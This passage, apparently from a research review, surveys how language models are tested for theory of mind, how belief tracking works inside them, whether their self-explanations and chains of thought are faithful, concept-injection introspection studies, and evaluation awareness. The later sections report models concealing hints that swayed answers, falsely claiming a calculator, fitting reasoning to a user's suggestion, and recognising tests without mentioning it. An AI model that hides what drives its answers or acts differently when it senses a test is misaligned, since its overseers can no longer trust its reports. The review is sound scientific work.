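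| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The results also depended on details of the prompt. When the transparent-bag story ended with Sam being delighted and the words "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred popcorn to chocolate by 58% to 36%. It preferred chocolate when the prompt contained an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which is apparently why an earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite result.

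Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers rather than learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general procedure for solving such stories, but the part it lacked may have nothing to do with minds.

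In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made small changes to the transparent-bag story to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent bag recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly. These models may have been able to reason about Sam's belief but not about what she could see.

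This explanation doesn't work for the question about Mark. He moved the cat himself, so the model didn't need to know anything about plastic or glass. It seems more likely that GPT-3.5 had learned to answer questions about stories of this type by naming where the object used to be.

### Had the models seen the test before?

A model could easily learn such a habit, because false-belief stories are common in training text. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony. But many of the test items had already been published, and Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training.

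One remedy is to write new items. For the published version of Kosinski's study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the same as six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues wrote an entirely new set of theory-of-mind tests, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

New items prevent a model from passing by remembering particular stories, but it may still have memorised the plot they share. Anyone who has read a hundred Sally-Anne stories could answer the next one by naming the place where the object started. To detect this, researchers need similar stories in which that rule gives the wrong answer, for example because Sally stays in the room and watches. The developer of a commercial model can also keep adding newly published test items to the training data, which Hu and colleagues call "training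 away". This improves the scores without changing how the model solves such problems.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues made much more varied stories in 2025 with a program called ExploreToM. It combines simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or sending a message, and keeps track of who knows what. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, then leaves and texts Charles about it. The model must say whether Anne knows the apple is salted.

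*OSCToM* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, describes how ExploreToM searches for stories that models get wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 9%, and Llama 3.1 70B got none right. Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question like the one about Anne. Because the program selected the stories for their difficulty, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in general, but they are good evidence that neither model had a dependable method. Strachan and colleagues found that adults sometimes fail altered false-belief stories too, so a fair comparison would require testing people on the same stories.

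### How newer models score

Recent models do far better than GPT-3.5. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 the Sally-Anne task and a version about what one character thinks another believes, and all three models got full marks on both. De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new items modelled on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the originals. On ten of these, Claude got full marks when it reasoned before answering and 70% when it didn't, while GPT-5 scored 85%.

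Almost every model failed the other four items. In two of them the containers are transparent, and in two the object is on the containers instead of in them. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu will look on the chest, although the flower is in plain view on the suitcase.

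De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But Claude's reasoning also fits the explanation that it recognised the plot and gave the usual answer. Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by adding a sentence in which Adu sees the flower as he walks in. If Claude still chose the chest, an inability to picture the scene couldn't be the reason. The new items don't include a counterpart to Ullman's question about Mark, which tests for memorised plots without requiring the model to picture anything.

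Another experiment tested for the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know where an object is overestimate the chance that someone else will look there. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias. It gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was (the believed location) and 0% to the one that held it. GPT-4o gave the believed location only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

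Slater and colleagues reversed the usual task by asking models to create beliefs in characters by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For example, a model could give a character a false belief about where a coffee machine was by sending the character out and then moving the machine. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Its success depended more on the setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, than the participants' success did. The participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text, so the comparison isn't exact.

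*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) describes a test in which two players, both the same model but each with a profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always made the expected choice when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, the expected choice was a common word unrelated to either profession, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to reflect on what the other player knew. Most failures occurred because a player chose a word linked to its own profession, which the other player had no reason to pick.

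The most capable models of 2025 and early 2026 could therefore solve the classic task and many of its variants, but still had trouble with some simple changes. Newer models may well do better on these.

### Forty-one open models

Nobody outside the companies can check whether commercial models saw a test during training. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead used 41 open-weight models and 12 stories written for a study published in 2023. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half the versions, the character who put the object away sees the move. The versions also differ in which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether it ends with what the character "thinks" or where the character "looks". Each story has 16 versions, for a total of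 192 passages.

For each passage, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two places as the next word:

log odds = ln p(original place) − ln p(new place)

If a model gives "garage", the original place, a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that had only learned to name the original place would get every false-belief case right and every true-belief case wrong, so it would score 50%.

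In 14 models, the log odds changed reliably in the right direction with what the character knew. The best models chose the right place in 74.5% of passages, and the average was 56.4%. The 613 human participants, who each read one passage, got 82.7% right. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Another seven models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%.

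These scores come from probabilities, which can underestimate a chat model's ability. Trott and colleagues checked this by asking the instruction-tuned models a question instead. Their average rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

The 2023 study found that GPT-3 leaned more towards the original place after "thinks" than after "looks for". Trott and colleagues found that the newer models generally did the same, and predicted that people would too. One possible reason is that writers often use "John thinks" when John may be wrong, and a model could learn this from text. People did show the tendency, about as strongly as a typical model, but what the character knew had a much larger effect on them than on any of the 41 models.

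This is weaker support than a new experiment would give, because the human answers came from the 2023 study. But that study wasn't designed to test the idea, so the prediction could easily have failed. The result also means that part of a model's success on false-belief stories may come from the verb in the question, which is another reason to include true beliefs in the test.

### Swapping one attention head at a time

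In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, gets the right answers. They repeated some of the experiments on Gemma-2-27B-it. They focused on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier parts of a text to the current position. Qwen has 1,920 of them, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

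Sahin and colleagues say that a belief diverges when it no longer matches the world. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would go to Elm Avenue to find it. If she sees the owner move the truck, she would go to Juniper Lane.

These two versions differ both in whether Alice's belief diverges and in the right answer. To separate the two, the researchers also used pairs like this:

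- **Story A:** The truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice misses it. She would go to Elm Avenue.
- **Story B:** The truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice sees it. She would go to Elm Avenue.

The right answer is the same, but Alice's belief diverges only in story A. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on story A and save the output of one attention head at the end of the prompt.
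2. Run the model on story B, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from Elm Avenue towards Juniper Lane.
4. Repeat this for every head and for many pairs of stories.

If the head signals divergence, the swap should make the model answer story B as if Alice had missed the move, and so prefer Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be. Juniper Lane isn't the right answer to either story, so the head can't produce this effect by carrying over the answer from story A.

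The heads with the largest effects were mainly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues also tested pairs in which the right answer changed but the divergence didn't, and the important heads for those pairs were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of effects were only weakly correlated across all the heads (0.21). When both the divergence and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the separate tests (a correlation of 0.98). This suggests that the model works in two steps, first detecting whether the belief diverges and then retrieving the right place.

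### Photographs and Python

A photograph can go out of date as a belief can, but it has no mind. Sahin and colleagues therefore wrote versions in which a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows the truck. They also wrote short Python programs. `b = a.copy()` makes b a separate copy of the list a, so b keeps its old values when a changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

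Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. With negative effects set to zero, the heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.90 between beliefs and code. If these heads had responded mainly to features of stories, beliefs and photographs should have been the most similar pair, but they were the least similar.

The same heads might still carry a different signal in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues calculated how the average output of each of 22 divergence heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They rescaled these differences to the size normal for belief stories and added them to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the model's preference towards the other place by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. (Each logit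 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Differences taken from belief stories moved it by 20.9 logits, and those from code by 15.6.

The signal transferred less well in the other direction. Differences taken from the belief task had 68% as much effect on photograph questions as differences taken from the photograph task. On code questions, they had 36% as much effect as differences taken from the code task. The tasks seem to share an important part of the signal, but perhaps not all of it.

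In the stories, the old place always comes before the new one, so the heads could have been tracking the order of mention instead of divergence. The researchers ruled this out with code. Swapping the heads' outputs still had nearly the same effect when the right answer was at the same position in both programs.

It's less clear how the signal controls the later heads. When Sahin and colleagues added a divergence signal at four times its normal strength to true-belief stories, the later heads attended more to the old place, but the model named that place in only 31% of cases. Removing the signal from false-belief stories had the opposite effect on attention, but the model switched its answer to the current place in only 5% of cases.

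### Is there anything special about beliefs?

These experiments make it unlikely that Qwen passes only by recalling stories, because remembering where Sally looked for her marble wouldn't help with Python lists. The model might still follow an abstract template, such as "use the old value if the update didn't reach it", but a template that works for beliefs, photographs and code is close to the reasoning the test requires.

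The results also count against the idea that the model handles these stories with a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. The human brain may have one, since a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although neuroscientists still debate what this means. Qwen may therefore give the same answers as people but compute them differently.

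Sahin and colleagues accept that the model may have other components that it uses only for beliefs. Their questions about the stories cover one character and two places, so the model never has to keep Alice's belief apart from Bob's. They also didn't test beliefs about beliefs or the complicated stories from ExploreToM. Larger models may work differently, and we can't tell from GPT-5's better results whether they do.

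*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes a mechanism that might be specific to beliefs. The prompts include both a belief and a fact, for instance that Anna believes a cup is blue but it's really red. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, one small part of the activations selected the believed colour and another selected the real one. Neither could substitute much for the other. But in a companion paper, the same researchers report that models use a shared selection mechanism for fictional and hypothetical statements too, so this may not be specific to beliefs either.

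The two accounts may describe parts of the same process. Sahin and colleagues changed what happened in the story, whereas Steele and colleagues mostly kept the story the same and changed whether the question was about the belief or the facts.

### Could prompting alone have found the shared mechanism?

Deborah Zaitchik published the photograph test in 1990 in a study of preschool children's difficulties with false beliefs. It requires only a story and a question, and the Python task is also just a prompt. Researchers could therefore have suspected a shared mechanism without access to a model's activations. They could also have checked whether models that do badly with beliefs do badly with photographs, and whether the same changes to a story cause errors in both.

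But correct answers reveal little about how a model produced them, and good models make few mistakes on simple stories. Similar patterns of error on harder stories would be better evidence, but they could also arise because some stories are longer or more confusing. Sahin and colleagues transferred a signal from photographs to questions about beliefs, which showed much more directly that the two tasks share part of a mechanism.

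Prompting is better at showing what information an answer depends on. Steele and colleagues wrote stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. When they changed only which painter the observer saw, the model changed its answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases.

Researchers can also learn something about the procedure behind a player's choices if they have a long enough record of them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated games, including rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z. They compared mathematical accounts of how a player might choose, from repeating whatever has worked before to predicting how the opponent will react. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents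 and performed better than people. Researchers can use this method to find evidence for one procedure over another without access to activations, but only among the procedures they include in the comparison.

A similar behavioural test could help explain the failures on ExploreToM. Researchers could rewrite the difficult stories with cameras in place of some of the characters and ask what each photograph shows. If GPT-4o fails because it has trouble tracking which representations are out of date, it should do about as badly with photographs. If it does much better with them, the difficulty is probably specific to beliefs.

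## Can a model's account of its own thinking be used as evidence?

Researchers can ask a model how it reached its answer instead of inferring its procedure from its choices and errors. They can treat the reply as behaviour to be explained, or as testimony, meaning evidence about the process it describes. If a model describes its reasoning differently to a child and to an engineer, that is an interesting regularity in its behaviour even if both descriptions are false. Testimony could save researchers a lot of work, but only if it is accurate, and the answers that models gave to personality questionnaires were a poor guide to their behaviour.

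### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a direct check of the model's account against its computation. When the model added 36 and 59, it used parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the total, and another worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

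Carrying the one does give 95, so nothing in the reply would make a reader suspicious. The model probably learned to add by getting better at predicting answers, and learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the one. Training didn't require its explanation to match its method. The explanation is therefore good evidence that the model can describe carrying, but almost no evidence that it used carrying to get the answer.

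People can also make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it, which is called confabulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a classic 1977 psychology paper on how often this happens.

### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be a better record of how the model reached the answer than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They rarely know the whole process, so they usually add one known influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it.

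Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. This made the models more likely to answer A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the answer and didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked reasoning models each question with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or included in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

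*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted disclosure better than its size did. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains of thought gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Irrelevant details also often flip individual answers, so some answers might have changed with any added text, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to disclose. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points between models.

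Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, and infers that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A keyword count is not enough to support that inference, because a chain of thought may repeat the hint while restating the question, and a final answer is usually much shorter.

Researchers can also plant an influence by writing it into a model's chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserted reasoning reliably changed models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned it in their explanations. They mentioned the most extreme insertions least often, and even Qwen3-235B disclosed those only 17.9% of the time. So a model's later explanation can leave out written reasoning that was an important cause of its answer.

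### Reasoning that isn't needed

Mentioning a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
- It may need to write something in order to have more room for computation, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes as it should.
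- It may encode information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should lower the model's accuracy.

Anthropic researchers studying model circuits found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the square root of 64, and it did. It couldn't directly compute the cosine of 23,423, but wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. When the user suggested an answer, it fitted its intermediate steps to that answer.

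Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it, which is becoming less common. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. By contrast, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

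Developers mostly want to know whether someone reading a model's chain of thought could catch harmful behaviour. A chain of thought can be good enough for that and still be a poor description of how the model solved a problem.

### Do explanations help to predict behaviour?

Hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models fall for hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

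gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models made decisions.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of steering it into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it steered the car into the men. The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6%.

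Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself by replacing its explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did slightly better in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. In every family, other models' explanations produced at least 88% of the gain from self-explanations. An outsider could therefore have supplied most of the useful information, perhaps because models tend to judge such cases in similar ways.

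Explanations are also less reliable about details. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes tests in which models had to name the smallest change to a case that would reverse their decision. When they could name any change that reversed it, they usually succeeded, but the changes were much larger than necessary. Telling the models to first predict their own behaviour made little difference.

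The same problem appears in more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), the models' stated reasons left out some factors that changed their decisions and emphasised others that had little effect. This may be partly because an altered number is easier to point to than an altered paragraph.

### What could an outsider work out?

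Privileged access is access to one's own internal states that an observer of one's inputs and outputs lacks. For example, people normally know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version for language models. The model must be able to get the information from its internal states, and an observer who knows only its input and output text must be unable to recover that information reliably.

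Some impressive self-reports fail this test. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly report its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then asked for a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model could infer the temperature from the text just as well.

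Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. This is good evidence of privileged access, but Singh and colleagues point out that the model might make these predictions by working through the situation internally. People can predict which of two films they would choose by imagining the choice, without knowing why they prefer it.

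Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters, using randomly generated weights for five attributes. One character might care a great deal about the noise of a washing machine and very little about its price. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights estimated from their choices. After training in accurate reporting, the correlation rose to about 0.75.

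Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have produced these results from common sense about washing machines. They had learned something about their own choices and could describe it. But they may have been reporting stored knowledge about each character rather than observing the decision as it happened.

A model can do well in other experiments without any self-knowledge. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations while processing them. They then gave the model some labelled examples and had it predict the group of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. In a similar experiment on conflicts between facts a model has learned and statements in its prompt, a classifier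 given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the published results. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, the classifier scored 57% on one measure and the model scored 48%.

The models may still have used their internal states in these tasks. The experiments just can't show it, because the input alone was enough.

Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns to remove the clues in the text. After each turn, the model received a score calculated from its activations, with no explanation of what the score measured. The model could raise the score only by changing its internal state without changing its words. Four models showed only small, inconsistent effects. The experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, which may be harder than reporting them.

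### Injecting a concept

A more direct way to test privileged access is to change a model's internal state while leaving its input alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models:

1. Record the model's activations for a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
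2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the recorded difference to the model's activations while it answers.

Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from noticing that it was writing about dust. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so their true rate of false reports is unlikely to be above about 3%. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

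The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the reports must have depended on the model's internal state. But they also contained claims that nobody could check, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the model may have invented them.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous reply and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report evidently depended on an internal state, since it was using those earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional. The report was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

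*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it. Some correct answers may occur only because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it.

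Injection also produced false claims. One was that Qwen felt as though it had hands, which appeared 29% of the time at one setting. Reports of injected thoughts appeared more often, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the whole result.

### The gaslight control

A model that detects only that something is odd might give the same report in response to an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this with what they call a gaslight condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they left its activations alone.

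Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, with few false reports. But they often classified the gaslight trials as injections too, possibly because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. The researchers therefore added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

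This is strong evidence that these two models weren't recognising injections as such. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders don't have access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected over the same words, so they could distinguish the text from the injected concept to some extent. But nobody asked them to distinguish an injected thought from one suggested by the prompt.

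Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its hidden states for every task, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from an internal representation *about* another internal representation. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. It would have privileged access and might be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent its own states as states. Passing the gaslight test wouldn't prove second-order computation either, because a more elaborate program of this kind could pass.

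### Evidence from inside the models

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 looked for the mechanisms behind such reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The test used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general.

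The researchers found "gate" attention heads, which influenced whether the model reported any change, and "router" heads, which influenced which position it named. When the researchers gave the router heads outputs from an injection at a different position, the model usually named that position instead. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, it tended to answer "none". Random changes of the same size didn't produce correct reports, which counts against the explanation that the model was simply detecting large activations.

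Zou and colleagues accept that their models may be detecting anomalies, but they count this as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. So they disagree with Singh and colleagues partly about what "introspection" means. Two attention heads that pass on a position do carry information from an internal state to a report, but only about that position.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that models can report only some of their internal states. The researchers altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and trained a linear probe to identify which one. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model was right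 89.6% of the time. The probe scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. The alteration leaves such an obvious trace that a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect anything else. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

The most encouraging results come from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices made on behalf of fictional characters, and compared the model at two points in training. At the earlier point, its choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the preference weights it reported barely matched its choices (0.25). By the later point, the fit of its choices had risen slightly, to 0.92, while the match between its reports and its choices had risen to 0.83. The choices alone would have given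 little sign of how much the reports had improved.

To see what had changed, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models from these two starting points. They estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to making choices and to reporting weights, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means they match and about 0 means they are unrelated. Models with accurate reports averaged 0.34, and models with inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. The accurate reports apparently drew on some of the same stored preferences as the choices. Scores for individual models overlapped between the groups, so the method can't yet verify a particular model's reports, and nobody knows whether it would work for anything more complicated than five numerical preferences.

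### When to believe a self-report

How much checking a model's report needs depends on the claim. Suppose a model says it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's age. To use this explanation as evidence about the model's behaviour, a researcher should change only the age and see whether the decision changes, then test whether the explanation predicts decisions on new applications. If it does, the explanation is useful even if the model has no special access to its own reasoning.

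To treat the report as testimony, the researcher also has to show that another model, given the same text, can't explain the decision equally well. If the researcher holds the text constant and changes the internal state the report is supposed to describe, the report should change to match. A similar change made through the prompt should produce a different report. To claim second-order computation, the researcher also needs evidence of a separate internal process that represents the first one.

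By these standards, reports of decision weights most deserve to be treated as testimony, at least in models that researchers have trained and checked on that kind of decision. Reports of injected concepts are some evidence that something unusual has happened, but much weaker evidence of what it was. A chain of thought is a good source of hypotheses, and it is usually more informative when it mentions an influence than when it doesn't. If a model writes that it used the user's hint, or that it thinks it is being tested, a researcher can remove the hint or the signs of a test and see what changes. If it mentions neither, they may still have affected the answer.

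A model's unchecked explanations of how it reached an answer, such as Claude's statement that it carried the one when adding, deserve very little weight as evidence. The same applies to a model's descriptions of what an injected thought feels like, which nobody can yet check.

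## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

People often behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which psychologists call an observer effect. Holtzman and Tan claim that language models don't suffer from observer effects. This is true in the sense that running a model doesn't change its weights, and researchers can start every run from the same state, so the model can't get bored or remember last week's session. But a prompt can look like a test, and anything in a prompt can affect the output. The claim therefore holds in general only if models can't tell tests from ordinary use, or if telling them apart doesn't change what they do.

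### Can models tell?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each one came from an evaluation. The leading models did much better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often recognise when they are being evaluated. This ability is now called evaluation awareness.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that sorting transcripts into tests and real use is different from noticing that one is being tested. An image classifier can separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but it can't detect whether its own computer is indoors. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, raise the practical problem that asking a model whether a task is a test changes the prompt, so the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised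 the test while doing the original task.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for test recognition in the activations of six open-weight models instead of asking the models about it. They built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, and scored new prompts by their position along it. They then checked whether these scores separated real users' requests from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty.

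The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen test question a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, so it ranked more than seven out of ten such pairs correctly. MASK questions also differ from ordinary requests in topic and style, so the probe may partly have been detecting those differences.

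The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to MASK questions from each model and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether they showed any awareness of an evaluation. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed none. The probe's scores also only weakly predicted which prompts would lead to a mention, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model and layer.

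That figure may understate the link, because the correlation could not have been high when mentions were so rare. If 6% of replies mentioned testing, and these were exactly the ones with the most test-like scores, the rank correlation would still be only about 0.41. A comparison with random directions in the activations is more informative. For four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than a random direction's. But when Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the test-like side, the models mentioned testing more. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts what the model will write about a particular prompt.

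A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older model. Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

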